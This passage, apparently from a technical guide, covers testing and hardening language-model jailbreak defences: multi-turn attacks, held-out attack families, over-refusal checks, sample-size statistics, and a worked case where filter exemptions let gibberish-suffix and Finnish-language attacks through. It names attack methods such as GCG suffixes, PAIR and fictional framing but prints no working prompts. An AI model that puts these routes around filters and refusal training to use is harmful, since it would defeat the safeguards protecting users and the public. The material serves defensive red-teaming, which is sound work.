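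A developer can start with an easy test that places known attacks after a few harmless turns. If this raises the attack success rate, the model's refusals depend on where in the conversation the request comes. A harder test lets an attacker spread the request over several turns and react to the model's answers. A judge then has to compare the final answer with the original harmful aim, because a judge that reads each message separately may find nothing wrong. If the model fails either test, the developer must revise the turns entry and train on whole conversations.

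### A family left out of training

A developer can estimate how well protection carries over to attacks that nobody has invented yet by retraining without one family of attacks and then testing the model against that family. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a comparison of this type for a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests, human-written templates and GCG suffixes together, and 96.4% when trained on plain requests alone.

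Training on plain requests, without any attacks, gave the same protection as training on two families of attacks. The protection may be real, or the test attacks may have been too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. A developer can check by running a fresh search for attacks against the version trained without the family. If that version resists those too, the developer has some reason to expect protection against related attacks. When the left-out attack changes the prompt in a very different way, the more usual result is that of PAP-AT, which resisted rephrasings but not suffixes.

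### Harmless requests in attack form

The last test puts harmless requests into the same forms as the attacks, including their fictional settings, suffixes, languages and earlier turns. Suppose a model refuses 2% of plain harmless questions and 40% of the same questions set in a novel. The setting alone accounts for the extra 38 percentage points. If the model also refuses 97% of harmful requests set in novels, much of that apparent robustness may come from recognising the setting. A suffix can garble a question so badly that nobody could answer it, so testers should also run this test on the original model for comparison.

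Knowledge tests didn't detect R2D2's over-refusal, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found the same problem with two defences that add text to the prompt. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but its refusal rates on XSTest were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than with no defence. XSTest doesn't put its questions in attack form, so it can't replace a test that does.

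The testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. The judge in *DoubtProbe* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if it withholds the harmless help and offers nothing materially useful. An answer with a warning does not count as a refusal. This is a sensible way to count refusals, but answer quality still needs a separate score, such as MT-Bench.

Harmless prompts that the model refuses can go back into training with good answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gets these answers from the model itself. It takes harmless prompts in jailbreak form from WildJailbreak, samples four answers to each, and keeps a prompt if at least one answer isn't a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the filter discarded 9% of the prompts. If refusals were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have discarded only about 1 in 1,000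 ($0.175^4$). The model was evidently refusing certain prompts almost every time, so the filter discards the prompts that most need a good answer. A person or another model has to write the answers to those prompts.

### How many requests a test needs

If an attack succeeds on $k$ of $n$ requests and $\hat p=k/n$, a common 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

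Six failures in 40 requests is a failure rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. A developer needs about 140 requests per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 15% from one of 5%. HarmBench has enough requests, but strong attacks are slow to run. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 requests against a single model takes six days on one A100 GPU.

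The formula assumes that requests succeed or fail independently, which an attack can easily violate. Chen and colleagues ran one version of their search three times on the same 50 requests, and it succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of them. For the first run, the formula would give an interval of 29% to 56%, which excludes the other two results. Within each run, the search for one request reused the suffix from the previous request, so a single effective suffix probably helped with many requests. Repeating the whole attack a few times gives a better idea of the uncertainty than adding requests to a single run.

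Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from some source and none gets a harmful answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the result supports a rate below about 1%. That estimate applies only to prompts from the same source, and it does not limit what an attacker could find by searching. If one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer, a random sample of 300 will contain no such prompt 97% of the time. An attacker who tries 100,000 prompts will almost certainly find one, and a guided search should need far fewer.

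### One revision from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a hosted chatbot that receives a million messages a day. It trained the model only on fluent attacks and relies on a perplexity filter to block gibberish. That filter may also block messages that aren't gibberish, since the one Boreiko and colleagues tested rejected more than half of the requests they translated into Finnish, Hungarian, Polish or Czech.

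The company's filter rejects about 8,300 harmless messages a day, nearly all of them code or messages in those four languages. After complaints, the operator exempts both from the filter. Nobody retrains the model, and the training set stays the same. Three kinds of prompt that the filter used to stop can now reach the model:

- strange suffixes in messages that the product treats as code
- strange suffixes in messages that it treats as one of the exempt languages
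- plain harmful requests in those languages, which the filter had been blocking by accident

The developer tests the whole product before and after the change, with 300 harmful requests for each attack and 150 for the Finnish test.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent attacks, as in training | 3% | 3% |
| Saved suffixes that passed the old filter | 12% | 12% |
| New suffix search against the current product | 12% | 58% |
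| Plain harmful requests in Finnish | 3% | 10% |

Results on the tests inside the training set don't change, and neither do results from replaying saved suffixes, because those attacks never needed the exemption. Only a new search against the current product finds the gap. The Finnish result has a simpler cause. The old filter blocked 100 of the 150 requests, and the model answered 5 of the other 50. The model now receives all 150 and answers 15. The failure rate across all 150 requests has therefore tripled, although the model still answers 10% of the requests that reach it and is no worse at refusing.

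The company left gibberish out of its threat model because the filter blocked it, but that reason no longer holds for messages exempt from the filter. The company can restore the old filter, build a new one with separate word-pair counts for code and each language, or keep the exemptions and add gibberish suffixes to the training.

| Choice | Suffix success | Harmful answers a day | Extra refusals a day |
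|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the exemptions, change nothing | 58% | 116 | 0 |
| Restore the old filter | 12% | 24 | 8,300 |
| Build a new filter | 14% | 28 | 400 |
| Train on suffixes | 9% | 18 | 6,000 |

Training on suffixes prevents ten more harmful answers a day than the new filter but causes 5,600 more refusals, or 560 for each additional harmful answer prevented. The gap between 14% and 9% could also be due to chance, since the test used 300 requests. The new filter is therefore the better choice for most harms, and the company can build it without waiting for another training run. Training on suffixes makes more sense if the answers could help someone cause serious damage, or if the company plans to sell access to the model without the filter.

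Neither choice fixes the Finnish result, because a good filter lets ordinary Finnish through. The company has to train the model on harmful requests in all four languages and on similar harmless ones. It then repeats the tests from the beginning. The harmless controls should now include code with odd strings and innocent Finnish questions about medicines and knives. The threat model should also record that any new exemption requires a new suffix search.

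### Attacks found in use

Once the chatbot is running, its logs and users' reports will contain attacks that worked. Before adding one to the training data, the developer should find out why training missed it. If the prompt was inside $N(x)$, the search was too weak. If it was outside, one of the limits was wrong, and the developer should widen the set instead of adding a single example. If the harm was missing from $D_h$, adding rewordings of the old requests won't help.

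A model learns little from a single prompt, so developers usually generate variants, as Google DeepMind did with injections that had worked on Gemini. The new data also needs harmless requests in the same form as the attacks. Retraining can work well against the attack it targets, as it did against PAIR in experiments by Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

An attack used in training is no longer a fair test of the model, and neither are its close variants. The developer should hold back some attacks for testing, splitting them from the training attacks by idea rather than by prompt so that the same trick doesn't appear in both sets. Even then, the model may have learned to resist only those tricks, so the developer needs to search for new attacks on the retrained model.

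Logs also give a biased sample of attacks, because developers see mainly those that a monitor flagged or a user reported, and someone who got what they wanted has no reason to report it. If the monitor and the training judge miss the same attacks, the monitor won't flag them for further training. Having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations helps find common failures but will seldom turn up rare ones. A developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't have these logs and has to rely on outside researchers and public reports to learn which attacks work.
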